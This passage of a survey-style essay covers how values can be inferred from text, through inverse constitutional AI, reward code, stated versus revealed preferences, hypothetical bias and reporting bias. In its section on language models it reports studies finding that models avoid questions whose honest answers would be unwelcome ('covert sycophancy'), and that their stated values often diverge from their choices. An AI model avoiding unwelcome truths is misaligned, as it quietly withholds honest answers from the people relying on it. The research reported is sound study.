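Reading the principles can expose preferences that people would not defend. Findeis and colleagues tested candidate principles on PRISM, a dataset of 1,396 people's choices between chatbot replies, many on controversial topics. The rule "select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" was relevant to 97% of the pairs and matched people's choices in 57.7% of those. Few people would list needless length among their values. They can reject the written rule, whereas the same preference inside a neural network might go unnoticed until a model started writing ever longer replies, as PARED's did. But to decide that the preference is a mistake and not a value, the reader has to make a normative assumption.

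A principle may fit people's choices without having influenced them. For example, "choose the longer reply" may fit even if people picked long replies because those contained more information. Findeis and colleagues therefore make no claim about causes, and they warn that quite different constitutions can explain the same data equally well. This is the same partial identifiability that arises when values are inferred as numbers. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, found a clear case in PRISM. DeepSeek v3.1 wrote principles such as understanding the user's concerns and putting them in the context of personal relationships. GPT-4o mini wrote principles such as inviting the user to elaborate and giving practical advice on cash flow. Each using its own list, DeepSeek v3.1 reproduced 65.7% of new choices and GPT-4o mini reproduced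 66.0%.

### Why a list of principles is not a decision rule

Suppose a program observes the woman walking to work and writes down two principles, "Choose the shorter walk" and "Choose the walk with more trees". Both are true of her, but they conflict here because the street route takes 20 minutes and the leafier park route takes 25. The list gives no way to resolve the conflict. Her reward function does, because it weighs time against trees. It ranks the park route higher as long as that walk takes less than 30 minutes.

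Clifford and colleagues distinguish three roles. The discoverer proposes the principles, the annotator decides what each principle favours in a given pair, and the executor combines the principles into a decision. In Inverse Constitutional AI, a language model usually fills all three roles. The executor could also be a simple procedure, such as a majority vote among the principles or a priority order in which the most accurate relevant principle decides.

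Clifford and colleagues compared executors on three sets of preferences between chatbot replies, using six language models and lists of 30 principles. They used both the original method and their refinement of it, ICAI+. ICAI+ discards principles that rarely apply or are often wrong on a small sample. For middling principles, it then shows the language model cases where the principle succeeds and cases where it fails, and prompts it for a better version.

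| | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| Choices matched by a language model reading the list | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Choices matched by majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Choices matched by priority order | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Choices matched by a decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |
| Agreement between the language model and majority vote | 73.4% | 78.4% |

Given the same original principles, the language model and the majority vote therefore agreed on about 73% of pairs, which is less than halfway from the 50% expected by chance to full agreement. The language model was more accurate because it could ignore a bad principle, interpret a vague one or bring in a consideration that the list omitted. Clifford and colleagues point out that some of this accuracy comes from the model's own unwritten preferences. They conclude that researchers should evaluate a constitution together with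 its executor.

Models interpret even a single principle differently. When two models both judged that a principle applied to a pair of replies, they agreed on which reply it favoured 72% of the time for the original principles and 73% for the refined ones. A model that repeated the task agreed with itself 81% of the time, so some of the disagreement between models is noise, but the gap of eight or nine percentage points reflects different readings of the same words.

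Refinement helps by adding exceptions to the principles. One refined principle favours concrete details "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format". The walker's list could also include "Choose the walk with more trees unless it takes over ten minutes longer". That exception is right for the park, but she would accept up to 20 extra minutes for a path with 20 minutes of trees, so each new route may need another exception. There are soon too many combinations to write out. Clifford and colleagues prove that a decision tree, which asks one question after another, needs at least 32,768 endings to reproduce a majority vote among 31 principles.

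### Rewards written as code

Code is also readable, and it specifies the trade-offs that a list leaves open. The walker's reward function fits on one line, `return -0.2 * minutes + 0.2 * minutes_under_trees`, and gives the same answer on every computer. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) infers reward functions like this, written in Python, from demonstrations.

A language model reads expert behaviour and random behaviour and writes several candidate functions. Each candidate then receives a score:

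fitness = average of log D over expert states + average of log(1 − D) over the other states

D is the confidence, computed from the candidate function, that a state comes from an expert. It resembles the classifier behind the log ratio. The language model then receives the code of a good candidate, along with states that the candidate scored badly, and rewrites the code. After several rounds, an agent is trained on the best function, and its behaviour is added to the random examples. In the next round, candidates must therefore distinguish the experts from an agent that has learned to exploit the previous best function. PARED refits its classifier for the same reason.

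Sapora and colleagues gave the language model no description of the tasks. For a simulated four-legged robot, agents trained on the inferred reward code scored 5,707 on average, while agents trained on the true reward scored 6,239. For a simulated humanoid, agents trained on the inferred code scored 5,809, while an imitation method with 200 demonstrations scored 6,521. In a maze game, the method used eight expert demonstrations per task.

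These environments give the code quantities such as positions and speeds, but text doesn't. A function that scores advice about a lost wallet, for example, must determine whether the advice is honest. The obvious way is to have the code call a language model, but that reintroduces the differences in interpretation that Clifford and colleagues measured.

### Constraints from good and bad examples

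Some values act as limits. If the woman never walks through the park after dark, no number of trees will make up for the darkness. Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, propose learning such limits from text that shows both good and bad behaviour. A correct answer about the capital of France could be a good example, and a wrong answer with an insult attached a bad one. From these, a program would learn a reward R and a cost C, then look for the policy that achieves

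the highest expected total of R, while the expected total of C stays at or below H

H is the highest cost the designers will tolerate. A rule in words, such as "Do not reveal private data", would correspond to a cost function.

Their experiment is much simpler than the proposal. An agent crosses a grid of 25 rooms, each identified by number in a short sentence, and has to reach the far corner without entering a danger zone. The researchers wrote the reward themselves. The program uses routes that do and don't enter the danger zone to learn the probability that each move breaks the rule. The learned constraint is a table of 100 numbers, one for each of four moves in each room, and contains no sentences. During training, the program subtracts half of this probability from the reward, so breaking the rule is penalized but not forbidden.

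The agent entered danger zones 0.83 times per run on average, compared with 1.76 times for an agent that had learned no constraint, but results varied widely between runs. A version based on DistilBERT, a small language model, never entered one. However, it reached the goal only 20% of the time, compared with 90% for the same model with a hand-written constraint, so it may have avoided danger partly by not moving far. The experiment gives modest support to learning constraints from labelled examples, but it doesn't show whether a program can learn them as sentences.

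### Values in real conversations

Researchers at Anthropic came closer to what Russell proposed by extracting values from a large body of text that nobody had sorted into good and bad examples. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025) used a random sample of 700,000 conversations between users and Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in February 2025. A Claude model kept the 308,210 in which the reply depended more on judgement than on facts. Another then read each of these and listed the values Claude showed and the values the user stated, in labels of one to four words. To protect privacy, no person read the conversations, and the system discarded labels that appeared in only one or a few of them.

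This produced 3,307 different values for Claude and 2,483 for users. A program grouped Claude's values into 266 clusters, then 26, then five, with some editing of the names by hand. The five top groups are practical values (31.4% of all mentions), epistemic values, which concern knowledge and reasoning (22.2%), social values (21.4%), protective values (13.9%) and personal values (11.1%). Claude's most common single value was helpfulness, which appeared in 23.4% of conversations, and the users' was authenticity, in 3.8%. Six values were among the ten most common for both:

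| Value | Conversations where Claude showed it | Conversations where the user stated it |
|---|---|---|
| Professionalism | 22.9% | 1.5% |
| Clarity | 16.6% | 2.2% |
| Thoroughness | 14.3% | 1.5% |
| Efficiency | 6.6% | 2.6% |
| Authenticity | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| Accuracy | 5.3% | 1.4% |

The main results therefore describe the model's values, not people's. Huang and colleagues also counted values that Claude's choices or framing implied, but only those that users stated outright. For example, if someone says they want a family reunion to strengthen family bonds, the method records "family bonds". If the same person hesitates between a resort and a cheaper campground, it doesn't infer that they want poorer relatives to be able to come. As a result, the method found no values for the user in 54.9% of conversations, compared with 1.4% for Claude.

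The labels also lose much of their meaning outside the conversations. Users most often got the label "authenticity" when the task was writing marketing content, fiction or career materials, so someone who wants an advertisement to sound authentic may count the same as someone who wants to live authentically. Frequency is also a poor measure of importance, because a value that rarely comes up may take priority over others whenever it does. Harm prevention, for example, tends to come up when Claude resists a request, and Claude strongly resisted users in only 3.0% of conversations.

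It isn't always clear whose value a label records. When Claude writes a prayer at a user's request, religious devotion shapes the text, but Huang and colleagues say it is debatable whether that value is Claude's. When Claude supported a user who had expressed a value, it expressed the same value 20.1% of the time. This mirroring may reflect a shared value, an appropriate response or flattery.

To validate the labels, six people reviewed the method's output for 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. They considered which values they would have named and checked whether the output covered them without inferring too much or too little. They accepted the output for Claude's values in 98.8% of cases and for users' values in 93.8%. Huang and colleagues did not measure how often two reviewers agreed. They also note that a Claude model reading Claude's replies may be predisposed to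 find them helpful.

### Valuing one thing for the sake of another

People value many things only as a means to something else, and neither a label nor a number records this. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx gives the example of Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination because she doesn't want flu. A utility function, which assigns each outcome one number for how much someone wants it, can show that Miriam values both being vaccinated and staying well, but not that she values being vaccinated as a means to staying well.

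He proposes calculating the value of an outcome o from what it leads to:

value of o = reward of o itself + sum of the impact of o on every other outcome x

impact of o on x = (expected value, as regards x, if o happens) − (the same if o doesn't happen)

Suppose that flu is worth −10 to Miriam and avoiding it is worth 0, and that she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%. Her expected value is −0.4 with the vaccine and −1 without it, so vaccination is worth 0.6 to her. If she were already immune, it would be worth nothing.

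This structure lets an observer infer values that a person has never had a chance to show. In the paper's example, Emmanuel Macron's cousin almost certainly doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom. An observer can infer this from the cousin's wish to stay healthy, without ever seeing the cousin near a scorpion. The same reasoning applies to catastrophes that have never happened. A learner that has only one number for each outcome it has observed can't make these inferences.

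The objection is stronger against a bare utility function than against IRL as a whole. IRL separates the reward from the transition probabilities, so a learner that knows what vaccines do could put all of Miriam's reward on staying well. De Font-Reaulx accepts that reinforcement learning already has the tools to represent such relations, but the learner can explain her behaviour without using them. A reward of 0.6 for being vaccinated and a reward of −10 for having flu both predict the same trip to the clinic. This is the same ambiguity as in the example of the bus that goes to either the park or the market, and it matters for the same reason. If the vaccine stopped working, a machine that had learned to reward vaccination would keep sending her for injections.

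A written principle can give its reason with the word "because", but the methods above mostly leave reasons out. Findeis and colleagues' rules take the form "Select the response that...", and Huang and colleagues' labels have at most four words. Reasons can help. When Li and colleagues trained models on rules, the models misused a safety rule to justify harm less often if they had also learned the values behind the rules.

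Agreement with people's choices can't confirm the reason for them. "She has the vaccine because it prevents flu" and "She has the vaccine because she enjoys visiting the clinic" fit Miriam's record equally well. To tell them apart, an observer needs to ask her or see what she does when the vaccine is useless. A sentence has an advantage over a number here, because Miriam can read it and say that it is wrong, but she couldn't judge whether 0.6 was right. Code could partly do the work of both, since a function can calculate the value of a vaccination from the risk of flu. But GRACE scores its functions by how well they separate expert behaviour from other behaviour, so a function that simply rewarded vaccination could also score well.

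## Stated values and revealed values

Miriam's explanation of why she had the vaccine helps an observer infer her values only if it is true. *Stated values* are what people say they value, and *revealed values* are what their choices imply they value. The two often differ, and text contains evidence of both, so a program that learns values from text needs a rule for what to infer when they conflict.

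### From shopping baskets to surveys

The idea of revealed values comes from the economist Paul Samuelson's theory of revealed preference, which dates from the 1930s and 1940s. Samuelson inferred what people prefer from what they buy, without asking them. Suppose a man spends £12 a week on coffee and newspapers. In the first week a coffee costs £2 and a newspaper £1, and he buys five coffees and two newspapers. Two coffees and five newspapers would have cost only £9, so he evidently prefers the basket he bought. In the second week the prices swap, and he buys two coffees and five newspapers for £12, although his earlier basket would now cost £9. His purchases now imply the opposite preference, and no fixed ranking of the two baskets explains both choices.

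IRL extends this reasoning from baskets of goods to sequences of actions. Samuelson assumed that people buy what they like best of what they can afford, and the first IRL algorithms similarly assumed that the demonstrator behaved optimally.

Many things people care about are not for sale, so economists also ask people what they would pay for them. *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (Crane, 2018) traces concern about the accuracy of the answers to the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, when lawyers had to estimate the cost of protecting Alaska's animals and plants. Economists call the difference between what people say they would pay and what they do pay *hypothetical bias*.

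### How far people's words and choices diverge

To measure the bias, researchers ask people what they would pay for something, then give them or a similar group the chance to buy it with real money. The sale has to be designed so that nobody gains by misstating what they would pay. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) describes a lottery that achieves this. Each participant names the most they would pay for an item such as a mug, and the lottery then draws a price. Anyone who named at least that much must buy the mug at the drawn price, and nobody else can buy one. Someone who values the mug at £6 does best to name £6, because if they name £9 they may have to pay £8, and if they name £4 they may miss the chance to buy it for £5.

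In 2001 the economists John List and Craig Gallet combined 58 comparisons from 29 studies and found that people overstated their preferences by a factor of about three. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2003), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, checked this work against the original studies and corrected 16 apparent coding errors, which did not change the main conclusions. However, List and Gallet had also concluded that people exaggerate more about what they would accept to give something up than about what they would pay to get it. That result depended on a single study, in which hypothetical values were more than 25 times the real ones. The study also elicited the two values with different methods, which may have caused part of the difference.

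Murphy and colleagues then assembled their own collection, limited to studies that used the same method for both values. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, later analysed a much larger set, and Schmidt and Bijmolt looked only at consumer goods and services:

| Review | Studies | Hypothetical value divided by real value |
|---|---|---|
| List and Gallet | 29 | About 3 |
| Murphy and colleagues | 28 | 2.60 on average, with a median of 1.35 |
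| Penn and Hu | 131 | Almost 2 |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt | 77 | 1.21 |

A few huge exaggerations account for much of the average in the second row, which is why it is higher than the median. In a typical comparison, people overstated by about a third.

If everyone exaggerated everything by the same factor, a learner could ignore the problem, since only the scale of the rewards would be wrong, but the factor varies. In List and Gallet's data, people exaggerated more about public goods, such as nature conservation, than about things they would own themselves. This difference remained after Murphy and colleagues made their corrections, though their own data gave only weak evidence for it. Suppose someone says they would pay £30 to protect a wetland and £20 for a jacket, but the first figure is three times what they would really pay and the second is 1.2 times. They would really pay £10 for the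 wetland and about £17 for the jacket, so a program that took the survey answers at face value would rank the two the wrong way round.

Some simple changes to the survey bring what people say they would pay closer to what they actually pay. Crane reports that warning people about the tendency to exaggerate reduced the gap in Penn and Hu's data by 41%. Stressing that honest answers mattered reduced it by 95%, and asking people how certain they were of their answers reduced it by 99%. Much of the exaggeration may come from people answering casually because their answers have no consequences. Hu cautions that the "real" purchases also took place in experiments, where people may know that someone is watching, so the gap in ordinary life could be larger.

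Psychologists have found a similar gap between what people intend and what they do. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, cite a correlation of 0.53 between intentions and behaviour across 422 studies, so intentions account for about 28% of the variation in behaviour. But this doesn't show that changing an intention changes behaviour, since people who already exercise are likely both to intend to exercise and to do it. To test this, an earlier analysis, *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006), collected 47 experimental tests in which a randomly chosen group received something that strengthened their intentions. According to Sheeran and Webb, the medium-to-large change in intentions led to a change in behaviour of only 0.36 standard deviations.

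Most of the mismatch comes from people who mean to do something and don't. In a 2002 review of studies of exercise, condom use and cancer screening, Sheeran found that a median of 47% of people who intended to act failed to do so, while only 7% of those who didn't intend to act did so anyway. Some people forget. In one experiment that Sheeran and Webb describe, after a five-second delay, 8% of young, healthy participants forgot what they intended to do, and 24% did when their attention was divided. Others lack the money or skill, give in to temptation, or follow a habit. A general value, such as caring about nature, is further from action than an intention to do a particular thing, so it probably predicts behaviour less well.

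### Professions and reports in the same corpus

An economist who runs a survey knows which prices are hypothetical and which are real, but sentences in a corpus are rarely labelled as stating values or revealing them. "We look after our neighbours here" could describe what happens in a village, express what the villagers aspire to, or rebuke somebody who walked past a neighbour in trouble.

The two kinds of sentence can point to opposite rewards. Suppose a program wants to learn how much people care about contacting the owner of a lost wallet with no money in it. In letters to newspapers, 95 writers in 100 say that they would contact the owner. In accounts of what people did, 40 in 100 contacted the owner, which is the share that Cohn and colleagues measured for empty wallets. Under noisy rationality with β at 1, the reward for contacting the owner, relative to doing nothing, is the logarithm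 of 95/5, or 2.94, if the program learns from the letters. If it learns from the accounts, the reward is the logarithm of 40/60, or −0.41. A program that treats every sentence alike would reach a conclusion that depends on how many of each kind it reads:

| Letters among every ten sentences | Sentences in which the owner is contacted | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 89.5% | 2.14 |
| 5 | 67.5% | 0.73 |
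| 1 | 45.5% | −0.18 |

The people are the same in every row. Only the proportion of letters to accounts has changed.

A better program would use a separate likelihood for each kind of sentence. Let h be how much people care about the owner, g what they gain by sounding honest in print, and e the trouble of finding and contacting the owner. Then

h + g = 2.94 for the letters

h − e = −0.41 for the accounts

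Subtracting the second equation from the first gives g + e = 3.35. The evidence determines the total effect of pretence (g) and trouble (e) but not how much is due to each. If the letter writers are perfectly sincere, g is zero, h is 2.94 and contacting the owner must be a lot of trouble. If contacting the owner is no trouble, h is −0.41 and the writers' concern is entirely for show. Every value of h in between fits equally well, and only a different kind of evidence could narrow the range, such as anonymous letters, which make g small because they earn their writers little credit, or wallets whose owners are standing nearby, which make e small.

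There are reasons to expect g to be large in published writing. Appearances had about half the weight in Murthy and colleagues' model of how people talk about a friend's cake, and publication adds an audience. Sheeran and Webb report that people are less likely to carry out an intention that matters to their identity when others notice it, apparently because the attention already makes them feel like that sort of person. Someone who announces in a magazine that they will become a serious environmentalist may therefore be less likely to follow through than someone who writes it in a diary.

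Reports of conduct have this problem too, because somebody has to write them. A memoirist who describes returning a wallet is also making a claim about their own honesty, and may remember that wallet better than the ones they ignored. Observers also make mistakes, as people did when Cohn and colleagues asked them to predict how many wallets staff would return. Contracts, wills, receipts and voting records are probably the closest a corpus comes to recording real choices, because each entry required somebody to give something up.

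### Which should count

Choices are useful evidence of values because they can require people to give something up. Anyone can write that they put family before work, but a parent who turns down a promotion to be home for dinner gives up money to do it. Choices also predict later choices better than words alone do, and they are harder to fake. A system that relied on the letters about wallets would predict that staff contact the owner of an empty wallet 95% of the time, and would depend too much on their goodwill.

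However, choices can mislead a learner even about someone who has nothing to hide. A learner may mistake people's errors for preferences. Sheeran and Webb say that most behaviour is habitual or an automatic response to a situation, so people often act without weighing alternatives. People can also choose only from what is available to them. A family that buys the cheapest food has shown what it prefers within its budget, but an observer who doesn't know the budget may conclude that the family doesn't care about good food. Schmidt and Bijmolt raise the same point about surveys, where people can name a price they could not afford. This may help to explain why hypothetical bias is greater for more expensive products. To that extent, the gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay reflects a lack of money, and the higher stated price may be an honest account of how much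 somebody wants the product.

Statements can also cover matters that no individual controls. Nobody decides alone how their country treats prisoners or whether a species survives, so their purchases contain little evidence of what they value in either case. People can also state their reasons and regrets. A smoker who says "I wish I'd never started" provides evidence that forty years of buying cigarettes does not, and a machine that learned only from the purchases would keep supplying cigarettes.

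People praise ideals they would not want to live by. Almost everyone speaks well of honesty, but few would want friends who told them every unflattering thought. A machine that took such praise literally would hold people to a standard they reject in daily life, perhaps for good reasons they never wrote down.

Both arguments assume that the learner is after one of the two records. *How Are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) instead treats revealed preferences, the tastes that would make sense of a person's actions, as evidence about *normative preferences*, the person's actual interests. The two are more likely to differ when the person leaves a default in place, faces a complicated choice, has little experience of the choice, has had one of the options marketed to them, or has to trade the present against the future.

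Passive choices can reveal preferences that differ from people's real interests. Suppose half of a company's staff join its pension scheme when they have to fill in a form, but 90% are in it when the company enrols everyone who doesn't object. Both figures measure revealed preferences, but people's real interest in saving can hardly depend on whether joining requires a form.

Beshears and colleagues list six approaches that together help to identify normative preferences. One fits a model that includes people's errors, as Evans and colleagues did for the diner and the doughnut shop. Another requires people to make an active decision, so that they can't just accept a default. The others look at choices after people have had time to learn, the combined choices of many people, what people report wanting, and what they want once they are well informed. The list therefore includes statements as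 well as several kinds of choice.

A corpus could support several of these approaches. Stories are full of active decisions because plots usually depend on characters making choices. Memoirs and letters written in old age record how people later judged their choices. Product reviews come from people who have used the product. A program would still need a normative assumption to decide which of these sources to trust when they disagree.

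### Words and choices in language models

Language models learn from text that contains both stated and revealed values, and researchers have begun to test whether the models' own stated values match their choices. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, expected a mismatch because the training text contains human inconsistencies. They wrote 23 general questions, each with several versions set in a particular situation. For example, one general question was whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs, and in its specific versions the model had to choose "she" or "he" for a nurse, then for an engineer. To measure how firmly a model held a principle, they asked each general question in ten wordings and counted how often the model endorsed the principle. They then counted how often its choices followed the principle. The two shares differed by an average of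 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and about 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Some of these differences aren't contradictions. One general question was whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and in the specific scenario a self-driving car could save five people by hitting two. Someone can consistently accept the first and refuse the second. Another general question was whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, and in the scenario the model played a man called Peter choosing between two women. The general answer is a belief about other people, so Peter's choice can't contradict it. Gu and colleagues explain the differences by saying that each situation makes a different principle more prominent. On that explanation, their result mainly measures how strongly context affects the models.

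Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, compared models' stated and revealed rankings of 16 values, such as truthfulness, care and privacy. They took the values from the principles that Anthropic and OpenAI publish for their models. For the stated ranking, they asked the models 1,200 questions, such as which of two values is more important to uphold. For the revealed ranking, they gave the models 3,000 dilemmas, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI discovers that another AI has been exaggerating the results of a treatment, and reporting it would halt trials that are helping terminally ill patients. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled each action with the values behind it. Whenever a model chose an action, its values scored a win over those of the rejected action, and the researchers used the wins to rate the values as chess players are rated.

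The rank correlation between the stated and revealed rankings was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With only 16 values, a correlation has to be beyond about 0.5 in either direction to stand out from chance, so these results are more safely read as showing no reliable connection between the models' stated rankings and their choices than as showing a reversal. Privacy ranked 14th among both models' stated values and first among their revealed ones. This difference may reflect the dilemmas as much as the models. An abstract question about privacy does not specify the stakes, whereas the dilemmas were written to include serious risks, and privacy violation was one of the seven kinds of misconduct they covered.

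Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, tested seven models on 56 values from a standard psychological theory, in 132 settings that combined 12 countries with 11 topics. In each setting, a model first stated whether it agreed with a value, then chose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. Their main measure runs from 0 to 1 and concentrates on the values that a model rejects. Scores ranged from 0.179 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.564 for GPT-4o mini, and the researchers estimate that random answers would score about 0.3. By a simpler count, the models' choices contradicted their statements in only 14% to 19% of cases. Two unrelated sets of answers that each agreed with 80% of the values would contradict each other 32% of the time, so the models' statements generally did carry information about their choices.

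When GPT-3.5 Turbo contradicted itself, it almost always rejected a value in words and then chose the action that expressed it, while Claude Sonnet 4 mostly did the reverse. In one example that Shen and colleagues highlight, a model agreed that loyalty mattered in American religious life, then chose to criticise members of its religious group openly when it disagreed with them. A person who valued both loyalty and honesty might do the same. Since any action involves several values, a choice that goes against one of them doesn't show that the chooser was insincere about it.

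### How the question changes the gap

Most of these tests forced the models to pick one of two answers. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) repeated Chiu and colleagues' comparison on 24 models and added two neutral answers, "equal preference" and "depends". On the abstract questions, models chose a neutral answer between 48% and 100% of the time. Mahajan and colleagues dropped these answers, ranked the values by the remaining ones, and compared this ranking with the models' forced choices in the dilemmas. The correlation rose for most models, and for the largest Llama 3.1 model it went from about 0.2 to about 0.7.

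Stated values match choices better when researchers discount answers that the respondent didn't hold firmly. The most effective correction for hypothetical bias in people does the same by asking them how certain they are. A forced answer to "privacy or truthfulness?" may be close to random, and a ranking built from random answers won't match the respondent's choices.

When Mahajan and colleagues allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. Models often answered that the choice depended on circumstances, which left too few definite choices to rank 16 values. Whether there is a gap, and how large it is, therefore depends partly on which answers the researchers allow. Mahajan and colleagues also gave each model its own stated ranking as an instruction before the dilemmas. This rarely brought its choices into line with the ranking,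 and the Claude models' choices moved further away from it.

The word "revealed" is also doubtful, because the models in all four studies answered questions about imaginary situations and nothing happened as a result. Economists would class such answers as hypothetical, however detailed the situations. They have a similar method for people, which infers what someone would pay from their choices among imaginary products. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that it overstated what people would really pay by about ten percentage points more than direct questions did, although many researchers had expected it to be more accurate.

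Wang, Lobanova and colleagues make this criticism of Gu and colleagues in *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), and in August 2026 they published an alternative. They had 20 models choose between two tasks and then carry out the one they chose. They define a preference as a stable disposition to choose one kind of task over another, leaving aside whether models feel anything. In the first experiment, one option was always twice as long as the other. Models chose the shorter version more often for tedious work, such as converting temperatures or alphabetizing words, than for creative work of similar length, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in models with greater general ability.

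In the second experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. They tended to avoid questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The researchers estimate that the models would choose an otherwise similar question over one of these about 86% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, because a model that avoids a question never has to flatter anyone. A purely verbal test might miss this behavior, since a model could give an impeccable answer about the importance of honesty and still avoid questions that call for it. But Wang and colleagues didn't ask the models to state their values about this, so they did not measure a gap between stated and revealed values. They also note that other features of the questions might explain some of the choices.

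Carrying out a task isn't quite the same as paying for a mug, either. A buyer who overpays has less money for other things, whereas it is unclear what, if anything, a model loses by sorting 160 words instead of 80.

### What the models can show about the writers

These results are not direct evidence about people. Human writers complain about tedious work, avoid awkward truths and fail to live up to their principles, and models trained on their writing show similar patterns, but the studies can't establish that the writing caused them. Developers trained these assistant models further after pretraining, which may have produced the patterns or hidden others. Wang and colleagues argue that developers are unlikely to have trained the models to dislike tedious work on purpose, but they couldn't trace the dislike's origin because they had no models that had only been pretrained to compare. They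 also list their lack of human participants as a limitation. The other four studies likewise compared each model's stated values with its own choices, not with those of people.

A model could learn a gap between stated and revealed values from its training text even if no writer had that gap. Suppose half the authors in a corpus write essays about principles and the other half write stories about what people do. Each author lives as they write, but the essayists value candour above kindness and the storytellers value kindness above candour. A model trained on both might favour candour when asked for a principle and kindness when asked what to do in a situation. In people, the gap is between one person's words and deeds, and a corpus that mixes text from millions of authors doesn't preserve the link between the two.

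Armstrong tested GPT-3 by simply asking it what Kasparov wanted. Later results suggest that a model's answer to a question about values may change when the question becomes more specific, or when the model is allowed to answer "depends". A researcher who uses a language model as a guide to human values but asks in only one way could mistake an effect of the question's form for a feature of human values.

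A more direct test would use a pretrained model without fine-tuning and a behaviour that researchers have already measured in people. The model could complete a letter in which the writer says what they would do with an empty wallet, and an account of what a hotel clerk did with one. Comparing many completions of each kind with the 40% return rate that Cohn and colleagues measured would show how much the model had absorbed people's claims and how much it had absorbed their conduct. The test would need a behaviour that the model hadn't read about, which would probably rule out the wallets.

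## Whose values a body of text records

A program that could separate people's claims from their conduct would still learn only about the people and events that reach its corpus. An act gets there only if someone writes about it, someone publishes the account, a copy survives online, and the model's developers keep it. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a similar chain for accidents involving AI and notes that the biases at each stage multiply. If a city clerk's good deed is twice as likely as a village clerk's to get through each of the four steps, it is 16 times as likely to reach the program.

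### How a corpus takes shape

Writing for print takes schooling, time and a willing publisher, so a servant in 1850 is more likely to appear in her employer's letters than to have left any of her own. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) describes how Cyc, a long-running project to give a computer common sense, once concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because everyone it had information about from that time was famous.

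Copyright and habit affect which texts are available online. Anyone can copy a Victorian novel, but many books from the mid-twentieth century are still in copyright, and most conversations are never written down.

Developers then remove some of what is left. The training corpus for Dutch described in *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) leaves out material from sources such as the discussion site Reddit and Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. According to the paper, these may be rich in "discriminatory, offensive or outdated opinions" without thorough filtering. Leaving them out protects a model from some prejudice, but it also excludes text by many people who never write for edited publications. Calling an opinion outdated is a moral judgement, like Frazier and colleagues' decision to use only recent *Goofus & Gallant* strips.

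### Frequency in text and frequency in life

Even a corpus with a fair sample of authors would give a distorted picture of what people do. Gordon and Van Durme counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times, "hugged" 610,000 times and "breathed" 725,000 times. "Won the race" appeared six times as often as "lost the race", and "was late" 15 times as often as "was on time". In the same year the United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes, yet plane crashes appeared in the text more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

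Gordon and Van Durme call this mismatch *reporting bias*. It matters for IRL because the inference depends on how often people choose each option. Under noisy rationality with β at 1, a program that counts reports of two acts, A and B, measures

log(reports of A / reports of B) = (reward of A − reward of B) + log(chance of reporting A / chance of reporting B)

The program is meant to estimate the first term on the right, but it can calculate only the sum from the text. If it treated the counts above as choices, it would infer that people prefer murdering to hugging by 1.54. For the lost wallets with money in them, Cohn and colleagues' return rate of 51% implies a reward of 0.04 for contacting the owner. If newspapers reported one returned wallet in 100 and one kept wallet in 5,000, a program that relied on them would infer a reward of 3.95. Only evidence from outside the corpus, such as Cohn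 and colleagues' count, could reveal the error.

Reading more newspapers may not help, because they tend to cover the same events. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared 15 causes of death in the United States in 2023 with their coverage by the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of these deaths and received 7% of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism together received more than half, although terrorism killed 16 people that year. The three outlets differ in their politics, but they chose very similar subjects.

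Reporting bias is also evidence about values. Gordon and Van Durme suggest that people leave out what their readers already expect, but include even unsurprising facts about things they care about. Reports of a forest fire mention the homes it destroyed and the people it killed, but seldom the chipmunks. A program could use the amount of coverage to infer that people care more about homes than chipmunks. But coverage doesn't show whether people consider something good or bad, since newspapers report both murders and weddings.

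Some sentences reveal what is normal without stating it. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break, and Gordon and Van Durme recommend collecting such sentences. The same approach should work for norms. Someone who complains that a guest "didn't even say thank you" shows that guests normally do, although few writers would bother to mention it.

Language models seem to learn some of what text leaves out. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that text mentions an object's colour less often when the object has one typical colour, so a program that only counted words would learn little about the colour of bananas. Smaller models exaggerated this reporting bias, but *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) found that the much larger GPT-3 and PaLM overcame some of it. *Event knowledge in large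 language models* (2022) reviews similar work on events and concludes that models correct for reporting bias only in part. Researchers could measure these corrections because they knew the objects' colours. Measuring a correction for values requires a separate record of what people value, and surveys provide the best one available.

### Whose opinions the models match

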